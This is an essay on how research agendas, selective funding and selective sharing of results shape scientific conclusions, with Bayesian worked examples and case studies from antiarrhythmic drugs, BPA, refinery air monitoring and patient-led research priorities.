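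The history of menopause is less clear-cut. Bueter criticises physicians for treating menopause as a hormone deficiency disease that requires synthetic hormones. According to Fred Hutch's *Women's Health Initiative* (2025), doctors prescribed hormone therapy widely, and people thought it was good for the heart, when the large research programme of that name began a randomised trial of it. In 2002 the investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested oestrogen combined with progestin, because breast cancer had increased and the treatment was not protecting the heart. Later analyses suggest that the risks are lower for women who begin treatment soon after menopause.

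This gap arose only partly because physicians were unaware of the rival hypothesis. Researchers had been publishing warnings about hormone treatment for decades, and many physicians knew of the hypothesis but gave it little attention. That was a mistake even by the strictest version of the value-free ideal.

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* mentions a case that is closer to a pure blind spot. The lining of the uterus breaks down and regrows in every menstrual cycle, so it is an obvious place to study tissue repair. Scientists refused to investigate it seriously, which held back their understanding of tissue repair in general. Someone reading the literature on wounds would have had no particular reason to notice that research on menstruation was missing.

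### The case for withholding belief

Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept nearly every example so far. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, treat it as uncontroversial that values influence which projects scientists choose, and apply the ideal only to the step from evidence to conclusion. To test whether values affect that step, they hold the evidence fixed and ask whether two people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from it. They call any point where this happens a bifurcation point. They doubt that scientists can remove every such point, or even that doing so would be desirable, but they think scientists should act as if it were desirable, because trying to remove these points has made research more reliable.

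Suppose a study finds that BPA had no effect on one strain of rat at the doses tested, and nobody has tried a more sensitive strain. A plastics executive and an environmental campaigner can agree on both facts. The executive may want to conclude that BPA is safe, and the campaigner that it is dangerous, but the study supports neither conclusion. Both should withhold belief until somebody tests a more sensitive strain. Bueter cites the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Susan Haack as proponents of agnosticism in such situations.

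Regulators can't always wait for the missing evidence, but they can act on a claim without believing it. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let policymakers decide whether that is enough to act on. One regulator might restrict BPA at a 10% probability of serious harm because substitutes are cheap, and another might not, but the scientists who supplied the figure don't have to take a side.

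Gregor Betz developed this strategy in 2013 for cases where scientists cannot agree on an exact probability. As Menon and Stegenga explain it, scientists can then give a range, or describe their uncertainty in words. If people still disagree, scientists can list the possibilities worth taking seriously. At each step they say less, but people with a wider range of values can accept what they say.

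Even some opponents of the value-free ideal have thought that pointing to the choice of questions is a poor way to attack it. Dressel recalls in *Inductive risk* that Richard Rudner, who published a famous argument against value-free science in 1953, was dissatisfied with critics who only noted that scientists need values to set their agendas. Rudner wanted to show that values enter the scientific method itself, when scientists decide how much evidence is enough. Dressel argues that even this decision does not force an ideally rational scientist to make value judgements in a way that refutes the ideal, although such a scientist sometimes ought to make them.

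One problem with this defence is that a report that only lists possible outcomes, with no indication of which are likely, is of little use to a government planning for climate change. Menon and Stegenga admit this and allow practical needs to limit how far scientists should hedge. Elliott objects more fundamentally that scientists virtually always accept claims in order to guide action, so there is little pure belief to which the ideal could apply. People may also find it hard to keep their values out of the inference. The experiments in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* suggest that moral, political and religious values tend to bias how people judge the link between a hypothesis and the evidence.

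These objections concern how people use evidence once they have it, so they would apply even if scientists had studied every question. A defender could answer them by asking scientists to try harder. Research agendas pose a different problem, because even careful scientists may not know it exists.

### Gaps that nobody knows about

Bueter replies to the call for agnosticism by arguing that scientists cannot postpone every decision that matters. Before they can assess a theory, they have to decide which theories to develop and which data to collect. They cannot stay agnostic about those choices, since even doing nothing leaves some theories undeveloped. By the time a scientist asks whether the evidence is good enough, these choices have already determined what evidence there is. A community could therefore obey the value-free ideal perfectly and still reach conclusions that depend on its values.

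Waiting for more evidence helps only if somebody is going to look for it. Suspending judgement about BPA was reasonable because critics had named the missing experiments. Physicians who believed that heart attacks were much the same in everyone had no list of missing experiments. They could have suspended judgement only by doubting everything they had not specifically checked, which would have left them unable to treat anyone.

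New data also need interpreting. Bueter describes the debate about whether hunting by men drove the development of tools in early humans. Archaeologists have since found female skeletons buried with what appear to be hunting tools. The women may have been hunters, but they may also have been the wives of important hunters, or rare exceptions. Which explanation seems most natural depends partly on the assumptions people brought to the discovery.

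This last point is weaker than the others. Data can still settle some things even though they need interpreting, and enough of these burials would make the rare exceptions hard to believe in. Einstein's readers also needed background assumptions, and they still changed their minds.

Unknown gaps are a more serious problem, and Betz's strategy does not remove it. His most cautious scientists only list the possibilities that deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't list a possibility nobody has thought of. In Okruhlik's imaginary series of theories, everyone would consider the list cautious even though it contained only sexist theories.

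Bifurcation points have a similar limitation. Menon and Stegenga count only disagreements between values that people actually hold, because the number of possible values is endless. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, nobody draws a conflicting conclusion and no bifurcation point appears. Menon and Stegenga recognise this danger and support bringing more perspectives into science to reveal hidden values. But their ideal works well only if the community already includes someone who sees things differently, which depends on who gets to do research.

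Defenders of the ideal are right that a blind spot does not violate it as Menon and Stegenga define it. The definition holds the evidence fixed, so it does not cover anything that affects which evidence exists. Bueter disputes the further belief that scientists who follow the ideal have kept values from affecting their conclusions. Values can affect those conclusions even when scientists follow the ideal fully.

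### Support, confidence and truth

Values could affect which claims get justified, how strongly the present evidence supports a claim, or whether the claim is true. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these three possibilities.

Everyone in the dispute can accept that values affect which claims get justified, because values influence what gets studied, and no one can be justified in saying how well an untested drug works. This influence can matter a great deal, as the tobacco industry's decoy research shows, though defenders of the ideal of value-free science sometimes treat it as too obvious to be interesting.

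Whether values affect how strongly the present evidence supports a claim depends on what one holds fixed. If the data, background knowledge and rival theories are the same, the evidence supports the claim equally strongly, regardless of who paid for the work or what they wanted. This part of the defence is correct, and if it were not, there would be no point in asking an industry for its data.

But people who read the scientific literature want to know how confident to be in a conclusion, and the right level of confidence can change when a new rival theory or a new kind of data appears. Elliott and McKaughan apparently deny that a new theory alters the evidential relation between the existing theories and the data, while Dellsén insists that it can. They seem to differ mainly over what to include in the evidence. Both could agree that physicians should have become less sure of their understanding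 of heart attacks once they took seriously the idea that women's heart attacks might differ. In this sense, values affect how well a theory is supported, because they influence which rival theories and data people have.

A reader can also become less confident in a conclusion before the missing research is done. If a toxicologist learns that nobody has tested a chemical at the doses people encounter, and that regulators rely on a threshold nobody has checked, the toxicologist has reason to be less sure that those doses are safe, but not to believe that they are harmful.

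A gap in the evidence weakens a conclusion when the missing study could have produced a result that counted against it. For example, a government might pay for a sound malaria trial only to keep its soldiers healthy. Its lack of interest in other diseases is no reason to doubt the result. But if it also had no interest in side effects that appear ten years later, there is good reason to doubt that the drug is safe in the long run.

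Values almost never affect whether a claim is true. BPA either harms people at the doses they consume or it doesn't, and neither a plastics company nor a regulator can change that by choosing what to study. Okruhlik does not suggest otherwise. She thinks feminist theories in biology are better than their sexist rivals and rejects the view that they are merely alternative stories.

The exceptions are claims about things that research creates. Boerhaave's entry on the peacock flower was true, at least of European medicine, if "no known virtues" meant that no physician had established any. A company that says there is no practical substitute for a chlorinated solvent may also be right, because the industry never paid anyone to develop one.

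## How to calculate the effect of selected research on belief

A short calculation often shows whether a gap in the evidence should greatly reduce a reader's confidence in a conclusion or hardly affect it. The calculation usually relies on Bayes' rule, which revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses when evidence comes in. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) by the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

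### A rival that nobody has thought of

In the murder mystery, the police suspected the nephew or the gardener and overlooked the doctor. Suppose a detective who considers all three starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the nephew, 0.3 for the gardener and 0.2 for the doctor. The evidence in the house has a probability of 0.6 if the nephew is guilty, 0.2 if the gardener is, and 0.9 if the doctor is. The police consider only the nephew and the gardener, so with the same 5 to 3 ratio they start with 0.625 for the nephew and 0.375 for the gardener.

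| Suspect | Probability of the evidence | Police: before | Police: after | Detective: before | Detective: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephew | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Gardener | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Doctor | 0.9 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.33 |

For the police, the products are 0.375 and 0.075, so the nephew's share of the total is 0.83. For the detective, who has no evidence that the police lack, the products are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.18, so the nephew's share is 0.56.

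The police have read the evidence correctly, and the detective agrees with them that the nephew is five times as likely to be guilty as the gardener. Leaving out a hypothesis doesn't affect comparisons between the others, but it makes each of them look more probable than it should. Reporting that one theory fits the data better than another is therefore safer than reporting that it is 83% likely to be true.

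If the doctor had been a much less plausible suspect, with a prior of 0.01, considering him would have lowered the nephew's probability only from 0.83 to 0.82.

The police could also set aside a probability of 0.2 for "somebody else" without naming anyone. But they would not know how probable the evidence is if some unnamed person did it. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the nephew's probability could be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.83. To narrow the range, somebody has to propose a specific suspect.

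### A study that nobody has done

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical is harmful at the low doses people encounter, and ten teams test it at high doses. If their results are equally likely whether or not low doses do harm, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same number, so the probability of harm stays at 10% no matter how many such studies are done.

Now suppose one team tests a low dose. Its study has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the result is positive, the products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for harm and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no harm, and the probability of harm rises to 64%. If the result is negative, the products are 0.02 and 0.855, and the probability falls to about 2%. Either result changes the probability of harm, which the other ten studies could not do.

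Before the study, the chance of a positive result is 12.5%. The probabilities of harm after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how likely each result is, average exactly 10%, the same as the probability before the study. The absence of the study is therefore not in itself a reason to think the chemical is harmful.

A low-dose study can also be too insensitive to fill the gap. With 10% power instead of 80%, a negative result would lower the probability of harm only from 10% to 9.5%. Ten independent negative studies with 10% power would lower it to about 6%, while a single negative study with 80% power would lower it to about 2%.

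### When a reader can correct for selection

These calculations don't account for how the evidence was selected, but often somebody has chosen which evidence the reader sees. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses an old puzzle to explain the difficulty. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each is equally likely to survive. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. This answer alone does not justify a in concluding that he and c are now equally likely to survive, which would raise his own chance from 1/3 to 1/2.

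Whether he is right depends on what the jailer does when both b and c are going to die. If the jailer tosses a coin in that case, he names b half the time when a is the survivor and every time when c is. By Bayes' rule, a's chance is then still 1/3. If the jailer names b whenever he truthfully can, a's chance really is 1/2. If that jailer had named c instead, a would know that he was going to die.

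In general, a reader can ignore how information was chosen only if that information was equally likely to reach the reader under every possibility it leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern, who give this condition, show that it holds rather rarely.

The statistician Donald Rubin, in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), found the weakest general conditions under which ignoring why data are missing always leads to correct inferences. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, restate these conditions for Bayesian inference. First, the data must be "missing at random", which means that whether an item is missing does not depend on its value once the observed data are taken into account. Second, the process that causes the gaps must be distinct from the quantity of interest, so that learning about one would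 reveal nothing about the other.

A reader can safely ignore journals' rejections if journals reject small trials whatever their results and everyone can see how large each trial was, but not if journals reject trials for disappointing results.

The same calculation applies to unstudied questions. If nobody tested a chemical at low doses because nobody thought of it, the gap has no bearing on whether low doses are harmful. But if a company avoided the test because its own scientists had seen worrying signs, the gap is evidence of harm. Suppose a company would skip the test 90% of the time if the chemical were harmful and 50% of the time if it were safe. Learning that the company skipped it should raise the probability of harm from 10% to about 17%.

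A reader who knows the selection rule can include it in the calculation. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A company publishes one positive trial. If the company ran only that trial, the reader should be 94% confident that the drug works. If it ran ten trials and would have published a positive one whenever there was at least one, the reader should be only 71% confident, because ten trials of a useless drug have a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result. A reader who doesn't know whether the company ran one trial or ten, and thinks both equally likely, should be about 80% confident.

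Knowledge of the rule also makes silence informative. If the company ran ten trials and published nothing, the drug almost certainly doesn't work.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the rule. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) does this either from systematic attempts to replicate published experiments or from the pattern of results across many studies of one question, then corrects the published estimates accordingly. For example, if null results are a tenth as likely to be published as positive ones, then 20 positive and 10 null results in the journals imply about 100 null results in all, or five for every positive one.

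When nobody can be sure which rule selected the published results, a reader can average over several. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, give more weight to the rules that better predict those results. They tried this on nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people can sense the future. They first allowed for two rules, both favouring statistically significant results in either direction. With these two rules, the nine results were about 98 times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When they added four rules that favoured only results in the desired direction, the ratio fell to 1.9. A reader who started at 50% would end up 66% confident in the effect instead of 99%, solely because the analysis considered more ways in which the results might have been selected.

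Bartoš and colleagues warn that such methods often correct too little on real data, where selection is messier than any simple rule. The methods also apply only to results that somebody obtained. Statisticians can use the pattern of published results to infer that null results are missing, but they have no such pattern for questions that nobody studied.

### How a sponsor can bias a field of honest scientists

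Unpublished results and unasked questions contributed to what the writer Thomas Moore called "America's worst drug disaster". Many cardiologists assumed that drugs that suppress arrhythmias would save lives, because these irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks. In a 1980 trial of one such drug, lorcainide, nine of the 49 patients who took it died, compared with one in the placebo group. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators attributed the difference to chance. Work on the drug stopped for commercial reasons, and the results went unpublished until 1993.

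Meanwhile, hardly anyone was testing whether other drugs of this class prevented deaths. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces this gap to a disagreement about methods. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the hypothesis about arrhythmias, warned in 1979 that the drugs "may sometimes aggravate arrhythmia and thus threaten survival". His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years and was expensive, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether arrhythmias stopped, which took days or weeks.

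Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs that the drugs had deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and became influential. The companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Researchers without industry money also began to use the quicker measure.

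The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, finally counted deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) gives the early figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had already prescribed the drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths.

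Cardiologists may since have applied this trial's result too broadly as well. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it to patients with other heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had had a heart attack in the previous two years.

Holman and Bruner call it industrial selection when a company finds honest researchers whose methods happen to favour its product and pays them to do more of the same work. The companies did not need to change Morganroth's views, because he recommended much the same methods before and after he worked with industry.

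Funding may influence a scientist's judgement in ways nobody can see. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. In it, 20 scientists choose between leaving patients untreated, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving them a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option that currently seems better to them, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

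The scientists measure success in different ways, and a scientist's method may make the drug look better or worse than it is. The simulation draws each scientist's apparent success rates from normal distributions centred on the true rates, and the variance of those distributions is the amount of methodological diversity. In each round there is a 2% chance that a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the methods of a remaining scientist, and scientists who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

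The company funds anyone whose methods make the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time. Funding adds either 20 or 100 trials per round. The extra trials influence colleagues immediately and also attract followers. If all the scientists run 75 trials each and one of them then gets 100 more, her chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5% to about 11%.

Even without funding, the community was less likely to settle on the better option as its methods became more diverse. The more funding the company provided, the worse this became. When all the scientists used equally accurate methods, the company had nobody to select, so its funding had no such effect.

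Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials per round. When the funder counted industry-funded trials, its grants made the community less reliable than it was without public money. A scientist who could run 60 trials alone could run 80 with the company's help, and so also qualified for a public grant. When the funder ignored industry-funded trials, its grants made the community considerably more reliable. So independent funding can worsen the bias, at least when it rewards sheer output. Holman and Bruner note that many of the industry-funded researchers in the real case also had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

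### A later test of industrial selection

In this simulation the company knows in advance how favourable each scientist's methods are. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real sponsor could know this and suspected that the assumption produced the result. They built a model in which the company has to learn whom to fund.

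The model has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. Each funded scientist does one study per round, which supports either the correct hypothesis or the one the company prefers. The scientists have a 55% chance of reaching the correct answer on average, though this varies between scientists. The company becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a favourable result and less likely after an unfavourable one. Half the time it chooses whom to fund at random, so that it doesn't commit too early to scientists whose favourable results were luck.

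When the company was the only funder, it still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the correct hypothesis. If their methods varied enough, it could get them to agree on the wrong one. Scientists in this model never copy each other's methods, so the bias does not depend on funded researchers training more students.

But unfunded scientists in this model do no research, so when the company is the only funder, it has chosen to pay for every study that exists. That is more extreme than the situation in most fields. When a second funder gave out money at random, the company needed a more diverse community to succeed. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto write that random funding seems to effectively counteract the bias. Their simulations support a slightly weaker claim, because with both funders, scientists took longer to agree on the correct hypothesis and sometimes never did. The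 paper also does not compare random grants with grants for merit.

In both models, diversity means variation in how misleading scientists' methods are. With an average accuracy of 55% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of scientists have methods that point to the wrong answer more often than not. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 40% do. More diversity therefore gives the company more misleading methods to choose from. This seems to count against the familiar view that diversity protects science from bias, but critics who want more kinds of people in science are hoping for hypotheses that nobody has yet proposed, and neither model includes those.

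### How genuine results can mislead

A propagandist can influence belief without paying for research, by choosing which of other people's results to pass on. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, which it calls selective sharing and which was part of the tobacco industry's campaign.

In the model, between 4 and 50 scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works between 51% and 70% of the time, depending on the version of the model. The scientists know only that B is either better than A by a certain margin or worse by the same margin. Each begins with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In each round, those who think B is probably better test it on a fixed number of patients, from 1 to 1,000. They share the results with either two neighbours in a ring or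 everyone, and each scientist uses Bayes' rule to update on the results they have seen. A run ends when all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better or all have given up on it.

The model also includes policymakers, who do no research and start out sceptical of B. They hear directly from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which B did worse than A's 50%. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists.

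Weatherall and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the truth. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists'. With a propagandist, the policymakers often became almost certain that A was better while the scientists agreed on B.

One version has 20 scientists, ten patients per study and a success rate of 55% for B. By chance, B looks worse than A in about 26% of such studies. If all 20 scientists test B, the propagandist gets about five of these unfavourable studies per round. A typical report from a scientist multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.2, while one from the propagandist multiplies them by about 0.55. On these figures, a policymaker has to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the combined reports to favour B, the better treatment, on average.

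The number is so high partly because a policymaker may count an unfavourable study twice, once when the scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. A policymaker who recognised the duplicates would need to hear from only nine scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers with many contacts.

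The propagandist does best when the difference between the treatments is small and the studies are small, because more of the studies then go the wrong way. The binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Success rate of B | Patients per study | Studies in which B looks worse than A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% |
| 55% | 1,000 | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% |

A larger scientific community can also help the propagandist. If a policymaker listens to ten scientists and the community grows from 20 to 40, the policymaker still hears from only ten, but the propagandist has twice as many misleading studies to send.

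Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only those unfavourable to B. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. If B succeeds 55% of the time, a single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish. Splitting the same patients into 1,000 one-patient studies would yield about 450 failures to publish. In this version, more scientists always help the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer uses the scientists' results.

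A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to mislead. In another version, a journalist reported one result on each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

The policymakers in these models update correctly on the content of each result but ignore how it reached them, like the prisoner who ignores the jailer's habits. Suppose a policymaker knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist forwards every one unfavourable to B. If five arrive, the other 15 were not unfavourable. If B were the worse treatment, about ten would have arrived. Receiving exactly five is about 15 times as likely if B is better, so the reports that mislead a naive reader should persuade an informed one that B works. In practice, readers seldom know how many studies there were, which is one practical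 reason to want a complete register of them.

### What the models can show about real fields

These simulations show that a field can reach wrong conclusions even if nobody lies and every result is genuine. Sponsored scientists often defend their work by pointing to their own honesty, but they can be honest and their research can still mislead the field. The simulations also show which conditions make the problem worse.

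These models cannot show how much of the bias in a real field comes from industrial selection or selective sharing. Nobody measured the 48% threshold or the 100 extra trials in a real research community. Weatherall and colleagues say that their model describes processes that could occur, and they rely on historians for evidence that the tobacco industry used them. They acknowledge that smoking was also part of the culture and that tobacco companies gave money to politicians. The model can't be used to estimate how much each of these delayed regulation.

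Results from one setting may also not hold in another. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews the family of models that includes both simulations. A well-known early result was that scientists do better if they communicate less, because they keep testing rival theories for longer. Later work found that this holds only when the problem is hard. Weatherall and colleagues found that when a propagandist is present, a long debate can even harm the public, because it gives the propagandist more time to spread misleading results.

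Holman and Bruner's model leaves out parts of the heart drug case. Its simulated scientists never question each other's methods, whereas Lown's group openly preferred to count deaths, so the simulated community is probably easier to mislead than a real one. The model also omits what companies did besides choosing whom to fund. Leefmann, drawing on a fuller account by Holman, reports that they published the same studies several times and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence, and that Morganroth used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion. Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest but deny that these were the main cause. The simulation shows that their explanation is possible, but historical evidence is needed to determine whether it is correct.

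A related model helps explain why accurate research on other causes can mislead. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows that obesity has risen and is 77% confident that sugary drinks contribute to it. If this person learns that inactivity definitely contributes, their confidence should fall to 63%, because less of the rise is left for the drinks to explain. This drop is rational given the model's assumptions, but it would be much smaller for someone who was already nearly certain about the drinks from studies comparing people who drink them with people who don't. Distraction is therefore most effective when such direct studies are missing.

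*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies both ideas to technology companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% of the articles had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment, and fewer than half of those articles mentioned the ties. A public funder following Holman and Bruner's better policy of ignoring industry-funded work would often not know which work to ignore.

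Industry ties were concentrated in a few people, as one would expect from industrial selection. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of support. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had ties. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics.

This fits the models but does not test them. O'Connor is an author of both the study and several of the models, so their agreement does not come from independent groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the companies changed what researchers studied, chose researchers already doing that work, or whether prominent scientists attract more offers. Looking at what each researcher worked on before the first payment would help to separate these explanations. Holman and Bruner did this for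 the cardiologist Morganroth by comparing his methods in 1978 and 1986, but one case cannot support conclusions about a whole field.

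## How to get neglected research done, and who should choose it

People who want a neglected question studied can do the research themselves, persuade scientists and funders to take it up, or press for a law that requires someone to study it.

### Research by the people affected

Louisiana residents sampled the air near refineries themselves, using a five-gallon plastic bucket with a bag inside. A hand-held vacuum cleaner pumped the air out of the bucket, and the bag then filled with outside air. Activists told residents to take a sample when the smell reached at least seven on a scale of one to ten.

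Ottinger (2010) argues in *Buckets of Resistance* that the bucket results were credible, to the extent that they were, because residents and regulators shared a laboratory method. Officials suspected that the bags were dirty or that residents had stored them badly, but they did not question the laboratory's analysis. In 1998 a bucket sample from Norco showed high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, an industrial solvent. Environmental agencies confirmed the result with their own monitoring and traced the chemical to a leak at Shell Chemical. According to activists, regulators almost never acted when residents complained of smells but had no measurements.

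In a direct test of the buckets in 2002 and 2003, residents around Houston and Galveston took samples with buckets and with the regulators' steel canisters at the same time, and an EPA laboratory analysed both. The readings agreed well only in some cases, so officials had some reason for their doubts about the buckets.

The largest response was the monitoring programme in Norco, which Shell and the neighbouring Motiva refinery paid for. The companies had followed the state's protocol, so they could declare that the air met state standards, and they implied that it posed no risk to health. Their equipment also took short samples when pollution rose, but the state does not compare these samples with its limits. Residents still did not know whether short bursts of pollution were making them ill.

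Ottinger notes that community groups could hardly afford to follow the official protocol, and that doing so would mean conceding that only averages matter. She suggests real-time monitors, which record both averages and peaks. California has partly adopted this approach. After a fire at one of its refineries, Chevron set up a monitoring system at the refinery's boundary, and the regional air agency then required such systems at all refineries in northern California.

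Even continuous readings do not show how much pollution it takes to make people ill. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *New Voices, New Approaches* describes a request for a list of standards for every chemical a refinery's monitoring station might detect. The writer had looked for this information before and found it unsatisfactory. Better information would require studying residents' health as well as their air, and few groups that sample air with buckets could carry out such studies.

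Federal funding for air monitoring and the number of public monitors have both fallen over recent decades, according to Alexander's *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* (2026). Louisiana's monitors are often miles from the biggest polluters, according to Alexander's *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (2026). When researchers from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the state's industrial corridor in 2023, they found cancer risks far above the EPA's figures in some areas. This supports the residents' demand for measurements closer to the plants, but making those measurements took a university with expensive instruments.

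Hess includes research by civil society groups among the ways to get undone science done, but some groups do not produce new research. *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (Hess, 2022) describes American campaigns over smart meters, digital electricity meters that utilities can read remotely. Local opponents worried mainly about the health effects of the meters' radio signals. They posted videos of their own readings and shared existing studies, but Hess found that they generated no new scientific knowledge. They did win a concession in California, where regulators in 2012 let customers keep an analogue meter for a fee.

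### Opening the agenda to more people

Most neglected questions need professional scientists to answer them, so the people affected have to influence what those scientists study. Hess uses the term "epistemic modernization" for the growing pressure on scientists and regulators to answer to patients, users, campaigners and other people with little power.

Smart meters show how uneven the trend can be. Because each appliance uses electricity in a distinctive pattern, a meter can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing. Privacy organisations asked California's regulators to limit how utilities used the data, and in 2011 the organisations announced that the regulators had accepted their recommendations. Engineers began developing ways to protect the data, such as adding up readings from many homes. But research on the health effects of wireless signals received little public money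 in the United States. In Hess's view, this was because the utilities needed customers to trust them with their data, whereas the industry saw health research as a threat.

That is plausible, but the two topics also differed in how clear the risk was. The meters obviously created a privacy risk, while it was disputed whether such weak signals harm anyone. A funder might have turned down the health research simply because it expected the research to find nothing.

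The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit organisation, gives patients a more formal role. It has helped to run over two hundred priority-setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* followed up 525 of these priorities and found that 17% had led to funded research. The figure is 45% with other outcomes included, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals.

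Funders might have paid for some of the same studies anyway, so the 17% doesn't measure the partnerships' effect. Tatum also found that questions were more likely to get funding if they ranked higher, or if they specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Careful wording may help, or the more specific questions may have been the closest to what researchers already did.

Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, compared 452 British studies of childhood cancer with the 23 questions that one partnership had discussed at its final workshop. The studies had received almost £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. A study could count towards more than one question:

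| Question | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
| Causes and prevention | 73 | £16.6 million |
| Relapse | 44 | £9.6 million |
| Psychological, practical and financial support | 8 | £0.7 million |
| A better experience of being in hospital | 0 | £0 |

Children had ranked the experience of being in hospital first. Four other questions also received nothing, including how to help survivors move to adult services and how to improve life with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months.

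Some of these grants predate the final list, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the partnership changed anyone's mind. The question about kinder treatments is so broad that most laboratory work on cancer fits it, and 85% of the studies counted under it were preclinical. Seventeen funders declined to take part or did not reply, and Bish and colleagues may have missed small charities. But several of the neglected questions are about daily life and care, and other reviews have found similar gaps. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about a fifth of studies of patients on or near dialysis addressed those patients' top ten priorities. None of the 70 studies that funding organisations supported dealt with itching.

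Researchers are more likely to follow a list they wrote themselves. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland drew up research priorities from its members' suggestions. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies at several hospitals have since addressed most of these priorities. The network had the staff and the motivation to carry out its own plan. But patients and families had no say in the list, and some doctors may have proposed projects they already intended to do.

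Lists are also more useful when a funder sets money aside for them. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, identifies gaps in the evidence as it works. NICE's *Better research, faster* says that the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) has awarded over £131 million since 2002 to projects based on NICE's recommendations. NICE reports that a newer scheme, which takes applications all year, has received 80 and funded 16 studies worth £29 million. The NIHR now runs a similar call for James Lind priorities.

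It is hard to tell how much any of this changes research as a whole. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* notes that large funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities. Publishing that figure every year would cost little and let outsiders see whether the share was growing.

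### Well-ordered science

A James Lind partnership works on one condition at a time, so its members never have to decide whether money for childhood cancer would do more good if spent on malaria. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard for that larger choice in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and developed it in later work. He calls science well ordered if it pursues the questions that representatives of all points of view would choose after an informed discussion.

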